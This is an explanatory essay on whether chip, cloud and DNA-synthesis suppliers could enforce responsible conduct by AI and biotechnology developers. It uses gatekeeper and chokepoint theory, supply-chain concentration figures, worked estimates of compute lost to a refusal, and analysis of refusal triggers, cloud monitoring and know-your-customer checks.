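# Chip, Cloud and Laboratory Suppliers as Enforcers of Responsible AI and Biotechnology

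## How a supplier could hold a developer to account

A cloud provider, which rents out computing power in its data centres, might learn that a customer is training an AI model in breach of the customer's own published safety commitments. The provider would then have to decide whether to keep supplying that computing power.

Supplier enforcement means using such decisions to hold AI and biotechnology developers to responsible conduct. A developer here is the company, laboratory or person that builds the AI system or biological product. An upstream supplier sells the developer something it needs, such as chips, rented computing, synthetic DNA or laboratory machines. The idea is attractive because a regulator may struggle to watch every developer, while some of these inputs come from only a few suppliers that most developers have to buy from.

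Governments already use private companies to enforce rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should help to enforce AI rules. It compares them with airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and with banks, which must keep records and act against illicit flows of money. Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because an airline acts under a statute when it turns a passenger away, whereas the cloud provider in the opening case can rely only on its customer's broken promise, which nobody has appointed it to enforce.

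### The two supply chains

AI developers train and run their models on compute, the processing power of specialised chips. The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce it. Chip fabricators such as TSMC in Taiwan buy those machines and manufacture chips designed by other companies, such as Nvidia. Server makers mount the chips with memory and networking equipment, and cloud providers install thousands of these servers and rent them out. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no cloud provider could refuse them service.

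*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) found that a few companies dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing outside China. It gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other inputs to AI. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. Chips are also quantifiable, few companies make them, and they are excludable, meaning that a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Refusal of service depends most on excludability, which an algorithm loses once its inventor publishes it.

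Suppliers in this chain differ in how directly they deal with the developer. ASML sells to chip manufacturers and has no dealings with developers, so if it refused to sell, it would stop a factory and every developer that factory serves. A chip designer can decline the next shipment but has little control over chips it has already delivered. A cloud provider supplies its customer continuously and can stop at any time, which is why most proposals for supplier enforcement in AI begin with the cloud.

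A biotechnology developer buys several inputs in parallel. Reagents are the enzymes, chemicals and growth media that experiments consume. Gene synthesis providers make DNA from a sequence the customer sends. Sequencers are machines that read DNA, so a laboratory can check what it has made. Contract laboratories run experiments or grow organisms for a fee, so a developer who hires one may never handle the material.

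Synthetic DNA has drawn most of the attention, because a laboratory can build some viruses from sequence information alone. *Safety by design* (Hoffmann, Diggans and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers did this with the virus that causes COVID-19 early in the pandemic. According to the paper, a few companies specialise in gene-length DNA, but the trade in pieces of under 200 bases is far larger and accounts for most of the different sequences that customers order. Customers can also make DNA in their own laboratories with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. The machines on sale in 2023 mostly made pieces of 30 to 80 bases, but Hoffmann and colleagues thought the technology could make pieces of more than 300.

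A gene synthesis provider has an advantage over every supplier on the AI side because its orders specify the sequence to be made. Many providers compare incoming sequences with those of known pathogens before they make anything. An order to a chip seller for general-purpose processors, or to a reagent seller for enzymes, reveals little about what the buyer intends.

### Gatekeepers and chokepoints

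The legal theory behind supplier enforcement predates both industries in their present form. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) considered when legislators should impose liability on people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer.

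Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* and applies to internet companies. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must have failed to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must lack sufficient reason of their own to intervene. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of the wrongdoer's wishes or access to other suppliers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered harm to innocent third parties, who here would include honest laboratories that wait longer for their DNA.

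Legislators can use the conditions about deterrence and incentives to decide whether to impose a duty, so those conditions don't matter when a supplier refuses voluntarily. The conditions about reliability and cost apply whether or not the supplier has a legal duty, because a gatekeeper is no use if the wrongdoer can easily bypass it.

New technology can also make a gatekeeper unnecessary. In 2005 film studios won a US Supreme Court case against Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software. Zittrain argues that the victory made no practical difference because the newest file-sharing programs often had no central service to shut down. A benchtop synthesizer could similarly remove the gene synthesis provider from the chain. The comparison is imperfect because someone still has to sell the machine, and that seller could act as a gatekeeper.

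The other founding idea comes from the study of international relations. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states use global economic networks to coerce one another. Networks of finance and information tend to grow unevenly, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, where joining is cheaper and everyone else is already present. Companies build the resulting hubs to gain efficiency and market power. A state with authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

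A state needs both a suitable position in the network and domestic institutions through which to give the order. Farrell and Newman conclude that in financial messaging, the system banks use to tell one another about payments, the United States and its allies could both collect information and exclude other countries. On the internet, the United States could collect information but had no institutions through which it could demand that another state be cut off.

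A company that refuses service on its own judgment does not quite fit this picture, in which the state decides and the company complies. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, offers a wider definition, under which any actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition can include a chip designer or a cloud provider. A more important limit here is that Farrell and Newman expect the theory to fail for commodities with many suppliers, so common reagents probably fall outside it. For supply chains, it is useful to define a chokepoint fairly strictly, as a point where so few suppliers exist, and replacing them takes so long, that their refusal stops the customer or seriously delays it.

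### What counts as a refusal

People often discuss refusal of service together with three other policies that work on the same supply chains. An export control is a government rule that requires a licence before listed goods or technology reach certain countries, users or uses, so a supplier that obeys one is carrying out the state's decision. Developer licensing places the duty on the developer, who would need official permission to train a large model at all. Locks built into chips need no decision by a supplier at the moment of enforcement. The proposals that Sastry and colleagues review include physical limits on how many chips a buyer can link together and remote controls that would disable a chip after delivery. The policies can be combined with refusal of service. For example, a licensing law would probably rely on cloud providers to turn away unlicensed developers, and Heim and colleagues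 include this among the tasks they would give those providers.

In an order refusal, a supplier declines one transaction because of what the customer ordered or what the order is for. For example, a gene synthesis provider might decline to make part of the smallpox virus but continue to sell the same laboratory everything else. In a customer cut-off, the supplier ends or denies all service because of who the customer is or how it behaves. Kraakman used the term "bouncer" for a gatekeeper who refuses to deal with people who seem bad by some simple test, and "chaperone" for one who knows the client well and monitors its conduct over time. A bouncer's test is enough for refusing orders if a list of forbidden orders exists, but to cut off an AI developer for irresponsibility, a supplier would need knowledge closer to a chaperone's.

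Refusals also differ in purpose. Some prevent a harmful use by withholding the thing that would do the harm, while others punish, or threaten to punish, conduct that took place elsewhere and without the supplier's help. The cloud provider in the opening case would be preventing harm if it halted the training run that breaks the commitments, and punishing the developer if it closed the account over a reckless model released last year from someone else's data centre. Gatekeeper theory was built for prevention, and it gives little support to a supplier who wants to discipline a customer generally. The chokepoint effect covers punishment well enough, but it describes how coercion works between states and does not justify companies that practise it.

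### The argument in six premises

The case for supplier enforcement comes down to an argument with six premises:

1. The developer cannot soon replace the input.
2. The supplier can tell irresponsible conduct from responsible conduct.
3. The supplier would give up the sale.
4. Someone entitled to make the decision makes it.
5. The refusal is lawful.
6. The developer then changes its conduct, and not merely its supplier.

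The argument needs all six premises. If they were independent and each were 80% likely to hold, all six would hold about a quarter of the time. But they are not independent, since a developer that cannot replace an input (premise 1) has much more reason to change its conduct (premise 6). Some refusals can also succeed without every premise holding fully. A gene synthesis provider that declines a dangerous order has succeeded if the customer never obtains the DNA, even if the customer does not change.

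Premise 2 looks doubtful for AI. A cloud provider can probably tell, from data it already holds, whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the work has used. According to Heim and colleagues, it cannot tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. So if the broken commitment in the opening case was a promise to test the model before training it further, a provider without that access would have learned of the breach only if somebody told it. DNA suppliers see more, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that screening software flags harmless sequences too often, and that suppliers generally do not know what else the customer will combine with an order.

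Money is an equally plain reason to doubt premise 3. Hoffmann and colleagues, some of whom worked for the gene synthesis provider Twist Bioscience, wrote in 2023 that companies that screened orders put themselves at an economic disadvantage, since no country then required screening. In AI, the sums are larger and the ties between suppliers and developers are closer. Sastry and colleagues found that most major developers of large models were either subsidiaries or partners of the three big cloud providers. *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby, 2006) draws on psychology research to argue that gatekeepers who serve a client's ends, such as lawyers, judge that client less rigorously than independent gatekeepers, such as auditors, and that this bias is largely unconscious. Laby was writing about financial markets, but a cloud provider in partnership with its customer also lacks an auditor's independence.

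The same ties can also create a conflict of interest, which is part of the problem with premise 4. Google rents computing to Anthropic, an AI developer, and also owns Anthropic's competitor Google DeepMind. If Google refused to supply Anthropic, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was conscience or commercial advantage. Accountability is a problem even when regulators back the arrangement. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) studied large firms that must write inspection rights into their contracts and punish business partners who break the rules, and warned that a badly designed system of this kind creates a broad area of unaccountable authority. Suppliers who act without a regulator would have even less authority to cite.

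Premise 5 seems fairly safe when one company declines a new customer, less safe when it drops a customer it has already promised to serve, and doubtful when competing suppliers agree to refuse together. Suppliers may have to refuse together, though, because only a joint refusal would stop the developer where no single supplier is a chokepoint.

On premise 6, Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. A developer might also satisfy its supplier with a new policy document and change nothing else.

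Premise 1 looks like the strongest of the six for advanced AI chips and one of the weaker ones for reagents and short DNA. It has gaps even for chips, because a developer with a full data centre can work for a long time before it needs another shipment, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models may be dangerous without needing much compute.

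## What makes a supplier a chokepoint

A laboratory that needs a few hundred AI chips for a month can rent them from many companies. The largest developers need so many that the industry measures them by the electricity they draw, in gigawatts, and few suppliers can meet an order of that size. The same supplier may therefore have strong leverage over one customer and almost none over another, so premise 1, that the developer cannot soon replace the input, has to be tested for a particular customer.

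### Six properties

Sastry and colleagues describe compute as detectable, excludable, quantifiable (easy to measure and verify) and concentrated in supply. They add that this supply is highly inelastic, meaning that output rises slowly even when buyers offer more money.

Excludability lets a supplier refuse a customer, and concentration makes the refusal more effective because the customer has few other places to buy. Quantifiability allows something milder than a cut-off. A cloud provider, for example, could hold a customer to its present number of chips and decline to rent it more. Detectability is useful mainly after a refusal, when the supplier wants to know whether the developer has found a gigawatt of computing capacity elsewhere.

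A supplier's refusal is effective only under two more conditions. First, the developer must have to wait a long time, relative to its own plans, before anyone else can provide the same capacity. Concentration does not guarantee this, since even a sole seller has little power if a competitor could open next month. Nor is concentration required, because a buyer with ten possible sellers can still be stranded if they are all sold out. Second, the customer must not hold a large stock. A chip works for years after its sale, but rented computing stops when the provider closes the account, so a supplier has much more power over a developer who rents hardware than over one who owns it.

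### Lithography and fabrication

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so chipmakers have no substitute to buy. If ASML refused to sell new machines, the supply of chips would fall only gradually, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have for as long as somebody could maintain them. ASML could reduce supply faster by withholding parts and service, which the factories depend on it to provide.

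TSMC's position is nearly as strong. It had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These figures cover every kind of chip that contract manufacturers make, including cheap ones for household electronics, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chipmaking. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all have TSMC make their AI chips.

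Replacing a supplier at this layer is slow because there is no spare capacity. The Tribune reports that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines, which make chips for AI servers, were running at full capacity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors about the same dependence in its IPO prospectus. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company said that efforts to build advanced chip factories outside Taiwan were at an early stage and might not much reduce the concentration in the foreseeable future.

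### AI chips and their substitutes

Nvidia is less of a chokepoint than TSMC, although it is the supplier most people think of first. Voronoi's sponsored chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five companies' shipments in the last quarter of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5% of the total. Google shipped 976,000 (about 22%), AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how well a given chip suits a given job.

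Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the most serious alternative. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Other companies can now get TPUs in large numbers. Anthropic leases TPU equipment from Broadcom, which helps Google develop it, and separately rents TPUs from Google. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Anthropic is by far their largest outside customer, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). AMD's first deliveries to Anthropic are due in 2027. Microsoft and Meta also design their own chips.

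A developer can therefore leave Nvidia if it has prepared its software. Code tuned for one family of chips must be adapted to run on another. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, citing *Fortune*, reports that Anthropic has built a coordination layer that spreads its work over Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD graphics processors, and that it told investors this reduces its dependence on any one supplier. A developer without such software would take longer to switch, perhaps much longer. All of these alternatives to Nvidia still depend on TSMC.

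China has the only substantial supply chain that does not run through TSMC, and its output is still small. Huawei's 132,000 H100-equivalents for the quarter were less than a twentieth of Nvidia's. Anthropic alone was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Huawei would have needed about nine quarters to produce that many at its rate for the quarter. Total Chinese output was somewhat higher than Huawei's figure, because Voronoi's chart leaves out Cambricon, another Chinese designer that Epoch AI tracks.

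SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, which export controls bar it from buying. Its total sales grew by 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers all its products, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. Ascend chips are a real but scarce replacement for a Chinese developer that Nvidia refuses to supply. An American developer that Nvidia refused could expect to get few of them, since Chinese customers would presumably be served first.

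### Clouds and neoclouds

Ownership of AI computing capacity is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. The five might be a chokepoint if they acted together, but none of them is one alone for a developer who can rent from the others.

A cloud provider also has power only over developers who rent from it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) use their parent companies' hardware. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates, and OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about 2.9 million of them. A refusal by outside cloud providers could therefore have affected a little under half of the five developers' computing.

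Neoclouds, the smaller providers that specialise in renting out AI chips, further weaken the large clouds' hold. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* describes how Anthropic was short of computing power in late 2025 and then signed dozens of contracts, some with neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners. Amazon and Microsoft had backlogs, while the miners and neoclouds already had land and electricity and could bring capacity into use sooner. Anthropic's deals with them include $50 billion for capacity from Fluidstack and $41.3 billion for capacity from Lambda.

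The world has enough AI chips to replace all those used by any one developer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, over ten times what Anthropic was using. But other customers are using those chips, so a developer that loses its supplier has to outbid them or wait for new chips.

### What one refusal would cost

The damage from a refusal depends on how much capacity the supplier provided, how much the remaining suppliers can add at once, and how long the rest takes to replace. If new capacity arrives at a steady rate once it starts to come, then

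lost computing = (capacity withdrawn − spare capacity elsewhere) × (months before replacement starts + half the months it then takes to complete).

A hypothetical developer gets 1,400 megawatts of computing from three suppliers: 700 from A, 400 from B and 300 from C. If one stops supplying it, each of the others can immediately add a tenth of what it already provides. In a slow case, nothing else arrives for six months, and the gap then closes steadily over the next twelve. In a fast case, the wait is three months and the gap closes over the next six. The last two columns of the table express the lost computing as months of the developer's original 1,400 megawatts.

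| Supplier that refuses | Withdrawn (MW) | Added at once by the others (MW) | Left at once (MW) | Loss, slow case (months) | Loss, fast case (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 70 | 770 (55%) | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| B | 400 | 100 | 1,100 (79%) | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| C | 300 | 110 | 1,210 (86%) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The developer survives in every case. A refusal by C would only inconvenience it, but a refusal by A can take away the equivalent of nearly half a year's work. The loss depends mostly on the share A held and how quickly that share can be replaced. The other suppliers' spare capacity makes little difference. If they had none, the developer would lose 6.0 months' work instead of 5.4 when A refuses in the slow case.

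The invented developer resembles Anthropic at the end of 2025. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo to its own investors, but this estimate deserves some suspicion because OpenAI is a rival. Epoch AI's central guess is that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about 52% of that capacity, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%. Across that range, the slow-case loss from a refusal by Amazon is about 3.4 to 8 months. The loss may be larger, because Anthropic also rented other chips from Amazon. The split between B and C is purely an assumption, because Anthropic has not published one.

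The replacement times are also guesses, though informed ones. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic links its present revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When Anthropic signed for several gigawatts of TPUs in April 2026, the first were due in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres and rents out part of them, made its first agreement with Anthropic in May 2026, and Anthropic expected to have all the contracted capacity by December. Replacement can evidently take well under a year if a supplier has finished or nearly finished data centres and is willing to rent them out.

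Measuring capacity at a single moment leaves out growth, which can replace what a developer loses but also raises the capacity it needs to keep up with competitors. Suppose the invented developer had planned to double to 2,800 megawatts within a year, with half of the addition coming from A. After A's refusal it has 770 megawatts, and the 700 it has already ordered from B and C bring it to 1,470 by the end of the year, even if it finds no replacement for A. That is roughly the capacity it started with, but only about half of what it had planned. Falling that far short could be a severe setback in this industry. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expected more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, so a competitor who stood still for a year would fall a long way behind.

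The developer would also choose which of its activities to cut. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026. If capacity divides as spending does, the invented developer needs about 380 of its 1,400 megawatts for customers. With 770 megawatts left, it could keep serving all of them by cutting research and training by about 60%. Moving work around like this is routine. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic used some of its Trainium chips for training in the evening and paused those runs in the daytime, when customers were busier. A refusal might therefore slow development of new models, which is what a supplier worried about reckless training would want. It would do much less about a dangerous model already on sale,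 because the developer would probably protect its revenue first.

By late 2026 Anthropic had a different set of suppliers, and the contracts it disclosed give some idea of which ones could now hurt it. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. By the same method, SpaceX accounts for about $37 billion of that, the Broadcom leases for $32 billion, Google for $16 billion, Amazon for $11 billion and Microsoft for $7 billion. Google and Amazon have a larger share when the deals are measured in electricity. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), relaying The Information, reports that Anthropic contracted for 14.8 gigawatts in eleven months and that Google and Amazon will provide 11 of them. Spending overstates dependence on suppliers that charge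 more per chip, and some of the dollar figures are only minimums. Gigawatts are a better measure of the capacity Anthropic would lose if a supplier refused to serve it, but The Information's own tally of deals may be incomplete, and the capacity will arrive over several years.

SpaceX's contracts expressly allow the supplier, as well as the customer, to cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 (IBTimes UK, *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, 2026). Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Its entire compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion a month. If Anthropic needed its usual 12 to 18 months to arrange a replacement, 90 days' notice would leave it short of compute for 9 to 15 months.

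Counting contracts can also make a developer look safer than it is. Tom's Hardware lists TPUs under Broadcom, Google and a group of future providers, and these TPU deals make up roughly half of the total deal value. Anthropic could lose any one of those sellers and keep the others, but all of them would be affected if Google stopped supplying the chips.

### Precision and reach

A cloud provider can identify a specific account and close it the same day without disturbing other customers. But it is also the easiest supplier to replace, as the table shows.

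Nvidia is harder to replace but further from the developer. Anthropic gets its Nvidia chips through SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, so to cut Anthropic off, Nvidia would have to make those companies refuse to supply it, perhaps as a condition of their next shipment. Nvidia has some idea of who ultimately uses its chips. It told its shareholders that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from its customers, and Epoch AI takes this to mean OpenAI. But chips already in a neocloud's data centre would keep working whatever Nvidia decided, unless its contracts provided otherwise.

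To cut off one user of Nvidia's chips, TSMC would have to refuse Nvidia, which would cut off all the others too. ASML is another step removed, and could only stop equipping a factory. Smartphones still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, so a refusal aimed at a reckless AI developer could also cause a shortage of phones. Suppliers further up the chain have more reach, since a refusal by TSMC also removes most of the other chips a developer might have turned to. But their refusals take longer to work. A cloud provider's refusal takes effect within hours if the contract allows it, a chip designer's at the next delivery, and a lithography maker's perhaps years later.

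Vertical integration protects a developer from refusals by cloud providers and chip designers, but it may make it easier for a supplier further up the chain to refuse that developer alone. A developer that designs its own chips to avoid depending on Nvidia still needs a manufacturer, so TSMC receives orders for those specific designs, either directly or through a partner such as Broadcom. TSMC could in principle decline to make Google's TPUs while continuing to supply everyone else.

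When a developer rents computing power, a cloud provider can refuse to serve that developer, but the developer can usually switch to another provider. Companies further upstream, such as chipmakers, are harder to replace but can rarely target a single developer that rents. Enforcement against one large developer would therefore require either several cloud providers to act together or an upstream company to act through them. Both approaches raise legal difficulties that a refusal by one supplier acting alone avoids.

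### Whether the concentration will last

A supplier's power may be temporary, because high profits attract competitors and a supplier that punishes customers gives them a reason to finance those competitors. So far, though, competitors have not reduced TSMC's share of contract chipmaking. *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports that this share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, and it later reached 72.5%. This is partly because catching up is expensive. TSMC's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $40.64 billion, more than three times what Samsung, its nearest rival, earned from contract chipmaking in all of 2025. The share of AI computing owned by the five largest companies also rose, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025.

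The objection is stronger when applied to one developer's dependence on one supplier. In about a year, Anthropic went from relying on one type of Amazon chip for probably half its computing capacity to having contracts for four families of chips with at least nine partners, though no supplier had refused it. Its main motive was a shortage of computing, but it also wants independence. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the buildings, power and day-to-day operation of data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. UA.News reports that the purpose is to depend less on suppliers who also compete with it. If a cloud provider often threatened its customers, more of them would presumably reduce their dependence on it.

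China is the best test of what happens when suppliers refuse to sell for years, although governments ordered that refusal. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Three years later, Nvidia was still shipping about 22 times as much computing power as Huawei, so the restrictions had not quickly produced an equal substitute. This comparison can't show how much Huawei would have produced without the restrictions, which hampered the company that makes its chips but also gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

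The objection is therefore mostly right about clouds and, so far, mostly wrong about advanced manufacturing. A cloud provider will probably have less leverage over a developer after using it, and perhaps after seriously threatening to. Refusing service could still be worthwhile if the aim were to delay one dangerous training run by a few months, but this leverage is a poor basis for supervising a developer's conduct over many years.

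## What counts as irresponsible, and what a supplier can see of it

A supplier that wants to refuse irresponsible developers first has to decide what counts as irresponsible and state a trigger, meaning the finding or event that will make it refuse. Some triggers are easy to defend but come too late to prevent much harm, while others come early but let the supplier refuse almost anyone it dislikes.

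### Five possible triggers

The firmest trigger for a supplier to act is a legal violation found by a court or regulator. These bodies can compel documents and testimony and will hear the developer's side, which leaves the supplier with little to judge. But they can find a violation only if a law covers the conduct, and the process can take years. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A subpoena or lawsuit is only an accusation, so a supplier that acts on one is using a much looser trigger.

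A breach of the supplier's own terms is nearly as firm if the terms are specific. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers add rules about AI development to their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative. The supplier can often establish a breach from its own records. Because the customer agreed to the rule, it can dispute only whether it broke the rule, but the supplier that accuses it also decides the dispute. A ban on subletting a cluster of chips leaves little to dispute, whereas a term requiring "responsible development" still leaves open what counts as irresponsible.

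A supplier could also act when a developer breaks its own published safety policy. This looks fair because the developer chose the standard, but most of the evidence is held by the developer, and the policies are often loosely worded. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated California's AI law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. A cloud provider would have had no obvious way to settle the dispute. Enforcing developers' own policies also favours those that promise little.

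A serious incident is easier to prove, because the victim, the developer or outside investigators can use computer logs and visible damage to show that it happened. The dispute is usually about whether the developer was at fault, since even careful developers can have accidents. A developer can also be careless for years without causing an incident.

The loosest trigger is an outside judgement that a developer is reckless. Researchers, campaigners, lawmakers and rating organisations can all make one, on whatever evidence they have and with no shared standard, so a supplier could always find somebody to support a refusal it already wanted to make. Still, only this trigger covers a developer that is plainly heading for an accident but has not yet had one or broken any rule.

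### What a cloud provider can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers and sorted the information available to providers by how close it comes to the customer's work. Customer records hold names, payment details and internet addresses, many of which a customer can fake. Billing records show the number and type of chips a customer used and for how long, which is hard to falsify. Providers also measure power consumption and traffic between machines to keep their data centres running, and some measure how hard each chip is working. Providers design their services so that they normally cannot inspect the customer's code and data.

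These records are probably enough to identify large training runs. Training an advanced model occupies tens of thousands of closely linked chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Inference, which means running a finished model, looks different because the model has to exchange data with its users. The provider can also estimate how much compute a customer has used:

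operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues calculated that reaching it would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak. But the H100's peak is roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and at that rate the same run would take about 38,000 chips. Even this simple calculation depends a good deal on its assumptions, so a provider should be cautious about accusing a customer near the threshold.

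Automatic classification of workloads has worked well in research. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means a false report to a regulator. A customer with something to hide could also disguise its workload, though this would probably slow it down, or split a training run among several providers.

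A supplier couldn't recognize a safety test from any of these records, because testing consists largely of running the model and recording what it does, which looks much like any other inference. Confidential computing may eventually help. Some chips contain a sealed area that could let a customer prove it ran a particular test and got a particular result without revealing its model. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. Even a perfect proof would cover only that test, and the developer itself may not know whether its safeguards will withstand an attack nobody thought to test.

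A chip seller sees even less. It knows the buyer, the quantity and the delivery address, but has no billing records or power readings to consult after delivery.

### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their largest AI customers, as banks do on account holders. The scheme would work in seven steps:

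1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at about the level that developers needed to train the leading models of 2023, and reviews it regularly.
2. The provider adds up each customer's use and begins the checks before the customer reaches the threshold.
3. The customer identifies its directors and the people who own or control it, and the provider compares the answers with government registries.
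4. The customer states what it wants the compute for. If it will rent some of it to others, the provider looks into them too.
5. The provider watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose, and exchanges warnings with other providers in case a customer is splitting its work to stay below the threshold.
6. The provider compares the customer with a high-risk profile defined by the government, and reports any match. The profile might include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need.
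7. The provider refuses customers whom the rules exclude, and keeps records of whom it served and whom it turned away.

Nearly all of this concerns who the customer is, which is the kind of check Kraakman's bouncer makes, and any well-known American developer would pass. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could also seek confirmation of safe development practices, but only if the government made the leading companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. They concede that a provider can collect statements about planned use much more easily than it can verify them. The banks' history shows that a duty to report does little without enforcement. By Egan and Heim's account, American banks complied poorly from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

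Governments have adopted only parts of these proposals. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A federal rule on remote access to advanced chips followed in November 2026. California's SB 53 puts its duties on developers, and no American law seems to require cloud providers to check whether their customers develop AI safely.

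### How many of the accused are innocent

Suppose that a cloud provider has 200 large AI customers, of whom 4 are violating its safety terms. Its check catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other customers. On average it flags 3.6 violators (90% of 4) and 9.8 innocent customers (5% of 196), so about 73% of the customers it flags are innocent. This happens because innocent customers far outnumber violators, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If only one of the 200 were a violator, about 92% of those flagged would be innocent.

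The provider can do much better if a second team reviews every flagged customer. The table assumes this team also catches 90% of violators. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it wrongly confirms 5% of the innocent customers it reviews. The last row assumes instead that it wrongly confirms half of them.

| Procedure | Violators flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flagged who are innocent | Violators missed |
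|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 3.6 | 9.8 | 73% | 0.4 |
| With an independent second review | 3.24 | 0.49 | 13% | 0.76 |
| With a second review that repeats half the false alarms | 3.24 | 4.9 | 60% | 0.76 |

The benefit of a second review depends mostly on its independence from the first. A second team that reads the same power and traffic records would probably misjudge the same unusual but harmless workload, so it needs another kind of evidence, such as the customer's own test records or interviews with its staff. However, the second review also lets nearly twice as many violators escape.

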